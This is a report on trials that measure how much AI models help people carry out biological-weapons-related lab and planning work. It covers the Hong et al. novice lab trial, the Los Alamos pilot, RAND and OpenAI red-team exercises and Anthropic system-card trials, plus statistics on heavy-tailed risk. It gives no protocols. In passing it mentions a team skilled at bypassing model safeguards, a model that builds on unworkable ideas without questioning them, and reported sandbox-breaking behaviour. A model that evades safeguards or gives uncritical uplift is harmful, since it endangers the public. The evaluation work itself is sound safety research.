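The cap makes no difference at the exponent for terrorism, but at an exponent of 0.5, raising it a hundredfold raises the average tenfold. Hardly any event in a historical record could be used to tell which cap was right. The cap can't be higher than the world population, but a disease might burn out or be stopped by an effective response long before it killed that many people.

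Removing the Black Death alone also lowers the average toll in Cirillo and Taleb's list from 4.9 million to about 3 million. The exponent is less sensitive to single events. Corral's estimate of it fell only from 0.34 to 0.33 when he restricted the data to epidemics between 1485 and 2000, which leaves out both the Black Death and COVID-19.

Taleb concludes that, with an exponent below 1, people should not base decisions about risk on the expected average or any other single estimate. He and Cirillo see this as a reason for more precaution, because the average of a short record will usually be too low. A sceptic could instead conclude that any figure for expected deaths from AI-assisted attacks reflects the assumptions of whoever produced it.

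Even with this problem, if AI makes every kind of success 20% more likely, expected harm rises by 20% whatever the exponent is, provided that some cap keeps the total finite. Analysts can also avoid relying on the average by estimating the chance that an event exceeds a chosen size, as Marani and colleagues do for epidemics. But a 20% rise in a tiny risk may not be worth much effort to prevent. Showing that it is would require estimates of both the starting risk and the size of the harm, and the historical data don't settle either one for deliberate attacks.

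## What did the laboratory trials with novices find?

Trials with volunteers can test whether AI makes people more likely to succeed at laboratory work, but not how many people want to attack or how deadly an attack would be. The only large public trial to test this ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, organised it, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The volunteers were beginners, so the results are better evidence about the average novice than about the few people who might be just short of success.

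### How the trial worked

The 153 volunteers could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They first had four hours of training in using language models, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and, from its release in August, GPT-5. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions.

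Volunteers were given five tasks, all with harmless materials, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The others were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement task. Volunteers received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

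Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, in advance so that they could not choose a more flattering one later. After the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

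Of the 153 participants, 128 came to at least 35 sessions. The main analysis kept the other 25 in their groups and counted them as not completing the tasks. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

### Did AI help people complete the whole sequence?

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Because only nine people succeeded in total, one more success with AI and one fewer without it would have raised the ratio to 1.23.

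The trial measured the difference in percentage points much better. The completion rate was 1.4 points lower with AI, with an interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. This is good evidence against a gain of 10 or 20 points for beginners like these, but very weak evidence about whether AI raised a small chance of success by half, the kind of gain the argument about small averages concerns.

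Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, a gap that a trial of about 150 people would have a 90% chance of detecting. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Both groups did far worse than the assumptions and the survey predictions. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

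An odds ratio of 2 would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the trial would have needed just over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had. But it was large enough to contradict the forecasts. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true rate for such volunteers was plausibly between 2% and 13%, well below the predicted 27%.

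In a post for METR, which evaluates AI systems, a co-author of the trial says the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk converged noticeably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

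### Results for each task

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Equivalent shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.15 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.36 |
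| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | −0.11 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.27 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.25 |

The last column gives the shift in ability that would produce each pair of rates if ability followed a normal curve. The five shifts average 0.18 standard deviations, close to the uniform shift of 0.2 used earlier to illustrate a small general improvement. The trial therefore gives a realistic size for a small uplift, although the true average could also be zero. The trial can't show what such a shift would do at a much higher threshold, where the effect depends on the tail of the curve, because at least 7% of beginners could do each task without AI.

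The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where a gap this large would occur by chance 5.9% of the time. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in AI's favour, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 80% against 63%, and statistically significant. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive nearly one time in five.

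People with AI also worked faster on some tasks. On average they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts instead of four. In the warm-up, the median was five attempts instead of eight. A real attacker would have more than eight weeks, but speed could still matter because the risk of discovery grows the longer the work takes.

More volunteers completed all three core tasks than would be expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the others. Multiplying the success rates predicts 1.5 such people in the AI group and 0.9 in the control group, but the actual numbers were four and five, respectively. Part of the gap arose because volunteers had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but allowing for that rule still gives a prediction of only about two people in each group. The numbers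 are small, but they suggest that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, as one would expect if ability varies a lot from person to person.

### Where the figure of 1.4 comes from

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses results from the others. It also allows some volunteers to be more able than others. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. Under the same assumptions, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

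By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper limit for the main result, which is the risk ratio for completing all three core tasks, calculated directly from the nine successes. The other interval is a prediction for one new task similar to the five in the trial.

The model estimates that AI made success at the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. One reason the estimate is lower is probably that the same people tend to succeed at several tasks, which limits how far the gains multiply. Another is that AI users did slightly worse at assembling DNA.

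Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than their preregistered result. Several versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Still, the interval includes the possibility of no effect, so "a 1.4-fold uplift" is a fair summary only if the interval is reported with it.

### Did AI users get further before failing?

Counting only successes doesn't distinguish people who failed at the last step from people who never started. So Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group had more people than the control group at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's own summary of the trial gives 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.

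The 21-out-of-22 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps were not independent. Nobody could reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so an early lead carried over to later steps, and the same volunteers did all the tasks. If the steps had been 22 separate coin tosses, a score that lopsided would come up about once in 180,000 tries. Hong and colleagues dealt with the dependence between steps by recording only the furthest step each person reached on each task. They then estimated the odds that someone with AI would be further along than someone without it. For each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%.

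The researchers had also registered in advance a milestone short of full success for each task, usually one fairly late in the work. A larger share of the AI group reached it in three of the four tasks, though chance could explain each gap. The shares were 75% against 65% for growing cells, 29% against 24% for assembling DNA and 18% against 9% for measuring RNA. In both groups, 13% reached the milestone for producing the virus.

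Partial progress matters to the argument because someone who gets further before failing has fewer obstacles left. Hong and colleagues suggest that such people may be more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible if more time or another round of advice would get them through the remaining steps, but less so if the last step is what limits success. In the DNA assembly task, the AI group's lead disappeared at the last step.

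### Did some people gain more than others?

An average of 1.4 could mean that AI helped nearly everyone by about that much, or that it helped a few people much more. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect varied with a volunteer's score on a non-verbal reasoning test, earlier experience of biology, earlier experience of language models, or use of YouTube. They found no sign that any of these changed the effect.

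This is weaker evidence of a uniform effect than it sounds. The researchers could test for subgroup differences only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks, and such tests need far more people than tests for an average effect. For each additional standard deviation of biology experience, the odds ratio for AI's benefit was 0.68 times as large, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36, so it could have shrunk by two-thirds or grown by a third. For earlier experience of language models, the figure was 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. Both estimates suggest, if anything, that the more experienced volunteers gained less, contrary to what people who worry about experts would predict. But these more experienced volunteers were still beginners, with an average score of about 5 out of 30 on the survey of laboratory experience.

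Also, most people in the control group managed to grow cells. The volunteers who narrowly failed were ordinary members of the group, whereas the argument about small average uplifts concerns people who are just short of succeeding at something extremely hard.

Reasoning ability mattered about as much as AI did. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on the non-verbal test had 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully. Access to AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

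More use of AI did not clearly help. The volunteers' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Each standard deviation of additional use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at growing cells, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The amount of use was not assigned at random, so the comparison can mislead. Struggling volunteers may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit, while more determined volunteers may have asked more and worked harder, which would exaggerate it.

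Forty per cent of the AI group appear never to have sent a model an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to describe a problem. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude. The METR post lists the failure to send images as one reason a trial might understate how much AI can help people who learn to use it well, but adds that more data are needed to know whether images help. In this trial, participants who sent more images did no better.

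Between the second and eighth weeks, volunteers with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suspect that video conveys some bench skills better than text, which fits the view that hands-on skill is a separate barrier.

### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

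Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The problem was worst in DNA assembly, where people with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, looked more closely at this task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to work out where people with AI had gone wrong. Before doing any bench work, volunteers had to choose components and a method on a computer. The researchers had expected AI to be especially useful for this planning.

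The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so planning looked easy and most people seemed to have failed at the bench work. But many of the 56 had asked for several components, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had used in their last attempt.

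| Stage reached, among people with AI | Number | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 of the 56 people reached the bench with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the bench work, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that model errors may explain part of the low uplift, and that a fixed barrier of hands-on skill may explain less of it than people had thought.

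They describe the rate as "as high as 41%" because nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would also have failed at the bench. People who arrived at a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than the rest, so 41% is likely to be too high for everyone else. The number is also imprecise, since 12 successes in 29 are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%. It covers repeated attempts over several weeks. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so the hands-on barrier remained substantial.

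The 41% also covers only people with AI. We would need to know how often people without AI made the same mistakes to show that bad advice reduced uplift. People without AI completed the task slightly more often, 18% against 16%, which suggests that the models gave little net help with planning but doesn't show that they made planning worse.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The older models were much worse at handling poorly worded questions, which matters because beginners often don't know what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial might find greater uplift.

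The numbers in the table allow a rough estimate. Suppose that better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and that 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would then have completed the task, or 32%, against 18% of the control group. That estimate is optimistic, for the reasons above, and covers only one task. Only 14 people with AI produced the virus, so without more help on the other tasks, even perfect help with assembling DNA could not have raised completion of the whole core sequence above 14 out of 77, or 18%. That would still be 2.8 times the control group's rate for the whole sequence.

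These figures also depend on the assumption that better answers from a model lead to better results in the lab. Tests of models alone can't check that. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) tested models on 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller study that came before the full results of the large trial. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a 2024 model, and five had only the internet. All ten attempted the same three-day task, which used bacteria to make a harmless protein, and those who failed could try again.

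| Outcome | With AI (of 5) | Internet only (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 | 2 |

The AI group's success rate at the first attempt was three times the other group's, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in AI's favour about one time in four. On the stricter measure, whether a test confirmed that the volunteer had made the protein, the groups differed by one person. The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, for instance by suggesting another question for the model, so the results don't show how people would have done without that help. The pilot's results are consistent with either a real benefit from AI or none, and its researchers don't claim otherwise.

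The study is more useful for what its staff observed. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and speak. Many found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The researchers say that switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but o1's answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

The two studies show how hard it is to choose a task for a trial. The Los Alamos researchers found theirs too easy, because most people without AI could finish it with some help, which left little room for AI to improve the result. They recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. The larger trial came close to that, but too few people succeeded in either group for a reliable comparison. A hard task leaves room for a large ratio between the groups' success rates, but measuring that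 ratio takes many more volunteers. One way to address this is to track partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did. The Los Alamos researchers also suggest splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one.

### What nobody has tested yet

According to Hong and colleagues, other hands-on studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, have also been small, short or both. No public laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners with 2026 models. The best measurement of laboratory uplift is therefore more than a year old, and several newer generations have replaced the models it tested.

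Trials take so long that newer models are likely to come out before they finish. According to the METR post, four new frontier models came out while the volunteers were still working. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which the post's author calls comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the faster tests that companies run on each new model still predict what people can do. The Los Alamos researchers also think a trial for every release is impractical. They suggest using a few large trials to identify where AI helps, then building quicker tests around those points.

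Even the large trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Its volunteers never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers simplified some of them, particularly assembling DNA, so real projects would probably be harder. But the volunteers had only four hours a day for eight weeks, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since more practised users, or tools built on top of the models, might do better.

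The most relevant missing trial for the argument about small averages would recruit people with more training. Active Site says that its method could extend to doctoral students, and the METR post urges researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. The post explains that these studies will be harder because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define for new research than for an established task, and work with dangerous applications needs closer oversight.

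## What did trials of planning and knowledge find?

Researchers can test much of the thinking behind a biological project without a laboratory by asking people to answer hard questions or write a plan, then marking the result. These in silico trials are cheaper than bench trials, and their participants have ranged from English graduates to biologists with doctorates. AI helped little in trials with 2023 models and a good deal more in trials with later ones. But whenever experts judged whole plans, even the best had serious flaws.

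### The first trials, with 2023 models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a role-playing exercise at RAND. Teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four invented scenarios. They had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant satisfactory.

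| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a gap that chance could easily produce. The published statistics imply that the true effect could be anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the exercise couldn't rule out a moderate gain. Model A also refused many detailed questions, so most of its users went back to search engines.

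Each score in the table is the square root of a biology mark multiplied by a practicality mark. One team got 4.50 for practicality but 1.25 for biology, so its score was 2.37, whereas the simple average would be 2.88. The score therefore behaves somewhat like the product model of an attack.

Both the best and the worst of these 12 plans came from teams with AI. This is what we would expect if AI helped some teams and misled others, but twice as many teams had AI as didn't, so chance alone would produce this result about 42% of the time.

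Mouton and colleagues also gave AI to three extra teams in the third scenario. Two had practical experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest marks. The third was expert at getting round models' safeguards but had no background in biology, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, only four experts marked its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers credited the team's biology mark to careful reading of published research, not to the model. A high score from a team with AI is therefore poor evidence that the AI was responsible for it.

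OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each broad stage from first idea to release, and experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

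On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons, although the gain in accuracy would have been if it had tested total accuracy alone. With only 25 people in each arm, a gain had to be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for even a single unadjusted test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study would probably have missed a uniform shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

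OpenAI also looked beyond the average, which few uplift trials do. In principle, a step would succeed only if it scored 10 for accuracy, but OpenAI treated 8 as high enough to cause concern and counted how many people reached it. On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it. For the experts, the effect across all five tasks was moderately large, though still not significant. A cut-off of 9 or 10 would have been closer to real success, but too few people reached it to compare the groups, except on the first task.

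### Novices with 2025 models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found much larger gains among novices given several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In its main result, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On a normal curve, that rise would take a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the small uniform shift.

Ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the short questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Testing the same people both ways cancels out differences in ability, but ten people are too few to show how the benefit varies across a population. The study charts the top half of performers separately, but the top half of so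 small a group doesn't represent the most capable few in a population.

The novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, and experts scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, and experts scored 31%. Experts still did better on molecular biology methods, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with AI. The comparison favors the novices, though, because they had up to an hour and a half for each question and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

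The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test the models scored 49%, about twice the novices' score, so the novices could have got more out of them. Refusals probably explain little of the gap, because nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, whereas RAND's teams had complained about safeguards.

AI did not help on the longest task, a multi-part virology exercise that took up to 13 hours. People with the internet alone averaged 58% and people with AI averaged 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect AI didn't help mainly because they had given every participant a published paper containing the key method, so the task tested how well people could interpret the paper rather than whether they could find it. The researchers had also left a required section out of the instructions.

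If that explanation is right, AI may have helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source, which a patient person could do with a search engine. But when the researchers analysed participants' written responses, more of the gain seemed to come from correcting major errors than from gathering information. The two findings may apply to different kinds of task.

The measured benefit of AI varied widely between coding tasks. On one, the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero. That task was too hard for all of them, so the result doesn't show whether AI brought anyone closer to doing it.

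### Biologists with doctorates

AI companies have since run their own trials, usually before they release a model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists such a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten participants spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The gain from Claude was large enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

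The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a later Anthropic trial with more highly trained people, biologists who had doctorates but no expertise in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published piece of virology. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

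The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. Secondary accounts give their average scores as 64% and 37% of the available points. A summary of the card by hugobowne, in *Section 2*, gives 27% as the lowest control score. The 37% and 27% may come from different control groups, because the card's chart also includes an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5, which had its own control group of 11. If so, the gain from Mythos Preview was about 27 percentage points, or a factor of 1.7, though that factor is a rough estimate because the control group had only six people.

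### Would any of the plans have worked?

A higher average score matters less if every plan is still unworkable. The biologists with Mythos Preview earned nearly two-thirds of the points, but their protocols contained an average of 4.3 fatal errors, and no one produced a complete protocol.

The count of fatal errors is more informative than the score because a working protocol would need to have none. The count also shows how an improvement in the average could affect the tail. The last column of the table gives the chance that a protocol would avoid all 18 errors, assuming purely for illustration that they are equally likely and independent.

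| Protocols written with | Number | Average fatal errors | Chance of a flawless protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 1 in 820 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 1 in 140 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1 in 90 |

On this assumption, cutting the average number of errors from 6.6 to 4.3 would make an error-free protocol 27 times as likely, even though the typical protocol would still be useless. A trial of a dozen people would be too small to show that change directly.

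The results give some reason to doubt that errors are independent. The best protocol had two fatal errors with Opus 4.6 and also with Mythos Preview, so the newer model improved the average but not the best result. Only two participants had fewer than four errors, but if errors were independent, we would expect about four such people among the Mythos Preview users alone. These numbers are tiny, but they fit a pattern in which nearly everyone makes the same few errors. Removing the easier mistakes would then raise the average score, but the remaining errors would still be fatal.

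The table also shows that these comparisons are noisy. People with Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.6 group had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four.

In a second trial described in the same card, ten PhD biologists had 16 hours with Mythos Preview to devise a plan for a catastrophe. Expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning the premise. That would widen the spread of results, because the model would speed up work on good ideas while leading people with bad ones further astray.

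Newer models have not changed this pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on research scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. These estimates of time saved are people's judgements, not measurements of how others did without the model. The results suggest that recent models save a lot of time but do not yet make the results of the work feasible.

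These trials measure what the models can do with Anthropic's safeguards removed, and most users can't get that level of help. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model.

### Did experts or novices gain more?

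Whether novices or biologists gained more depends on how the gain is measured. Novices' accuracy on written questions rose about 3.4-fold, compared with about 1.7-fold for biologists' protocol scores, but the biologists gained 27 percentage points and the novices 12. The tests were so different that neither comparison means much.

OpenAI's 2024 trial gave both groups the same tasks, and the experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. But the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. So the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards, and with 25 people in each arm, the difference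 in gains could also be due to chance.

Experts gave a different impression when Anthropic asked more than a dozen of them to test Mythos Preview. Several independently concluded that the model helps users most in the fields they know least about. One cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly objects that users who need the advice cannot judge it. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning a useful time-saver, and no expert gave the model a 4.

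For the argument about small averages, how close AI brings someone to success matters more than the size of their gain. In the trials, experts came closer. Those who tested Mythos Preview could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, while the ten biologists without weapons expertise could not do so consistently. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have. If so, a trial of novices could find the larger proportional gain even though the increase in danger came mainly from people with more training.

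Anthropic's concern has moved in the same direction. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the next version, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, so its assessment now focuses on whether they can replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers ask for larger trials with human participants.

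### Why a written score may not carry over to the bench

The written and laboratory trials of novices used models of the same generation but found effects of very different sizes. The effect was about 0.7 standard deviations on written questions, but it averaged only about 0.2 across the laboratory tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and could have been zero. The participants and tasks differed, but there are several reasons to expect such a gap.

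Scores on written tests partly measure the model's ability rather than the person's. In the trial of novices on written questions, people with AI wrote answers averaging 92 words, against 41 for people without it, and the style suggested that many had copied the model's text. Four in five people with AI asked it for a direct answer to a key question. People can copy a correct answer without understanding it, but they have to carry out a laboratory procedure themselves.

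Written questions, even those about troubleshooting, also help the person answering by revealing that there is a problem to find. Someone working in a lab would have to notice the problem themselves. In one set of questions about laboratory protocols, the test's designers inserted errors into published methods and asked people to find them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that a real attacker could look up the correct version, and that it is unclear how well the artificial errors resemble real ones. Epoch AI considers the virology troubleshooting test more relevant because its questions target practical knowledge that is hard to find in publications.

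Novices were also overconfident. Those who said they were 100% sure of their answers were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A confident mistake that would lose one mark on a written test can waste weeks of work in a laboratory, and the person may not find out which step went wrong.

Even someone with a perfect plan would have to carry it out. Anthropic stresses that a protocol with full marks would still be far from a successful result, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. In its summary of the novice study, Scale AI also notes that people would still need to turn the knowledge into action. OpenAI found during its trial that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since attacks are nonetheless rare, it inferred that the bottleneck is more likely to be access to a laboratory or relevant expertise.

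These reasons apply most strongly to beginners. A written trial might predict real uplift fairly well for biologists who already have the hands-on skill, but no public trial has tested this in the laboratory.

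## Can a null average hide decisive help to a few people?

Hong and colleagues found no clear difference between beginners with and without AI in how many finished the core laboratory tasks. AI could still have given decisive help to a few people. It might have helped some volunteers and misled about as many others, so that gains and losses cancelled. Or it might have helped so few that the trial couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. A larger trial would eventually reveal rare help, but if gains and losses cancel, the two groups' success rates will be equal however large the trial is.

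### What two success rates can show about individuals

Each volunteer would either succeed or fail with AI, and either succeed or fail without it. AI doesn't change the result for people who would succeed either way or fail either way. It helps those who would succeed only with it and harms those who would succeed only without it, where "harm" means that the person fails because of AI. A trial puts each volunteer in one group, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", as *A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses* explains.

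Random assignment lets researchers estimate AI's average effect, but not its effect on any one person. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, and nobody can tell which of them, if any, would have failed without it. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, warns that for the same reason researchers can't use a two-group trial to tell which patients responded to a drug.

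Many patterns of individual effects produce the same average. *Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates this with sets of imaginary plots that all have an average effect of 0.1. In one, everyone gains the same amount. In another, most people gain nothing and a few gain a lot. In a third, effects are large only in an intermediate zone. The argument about small averages assumes this third pattern, in which beginners can't use the help, experts don't need it, and people in between gain a great deal.

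The two success rates do limit how many people AI could have helped. Everyone who succeeds with AI either needed it or would have succeeded anyway, so the share helped can't exceed the success rate with AI. It also can't exceed the failure rate without AI, since AI can only help people who would otherwise fail. And the share helped minus the share harmed must equal the average effect. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it, then

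max(p₁ − p₀, 0) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that, even with infinite data, the limits on the share harmed are the tightest possible if researchers know nothing else about the people in the trial. The table applies both formulas to the trial by Hong and colleagues, taking the observed rates at face value.

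| Task | With AI | Without AI | Share helped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0 to 5.2% | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6% to 44.7% | 0 to 31.2% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3% to 18.2% | 0 to 11.8% |

For the core tasks, one extreme is that AI helped nobody and caused 1.4% of people to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The other is that all four people who succeeded with AI needed it, while everyone who could have succeeded without it failed because of it. The true success rate with AI could also plausibly be as high as 13%, so the share of people it helped could be too.

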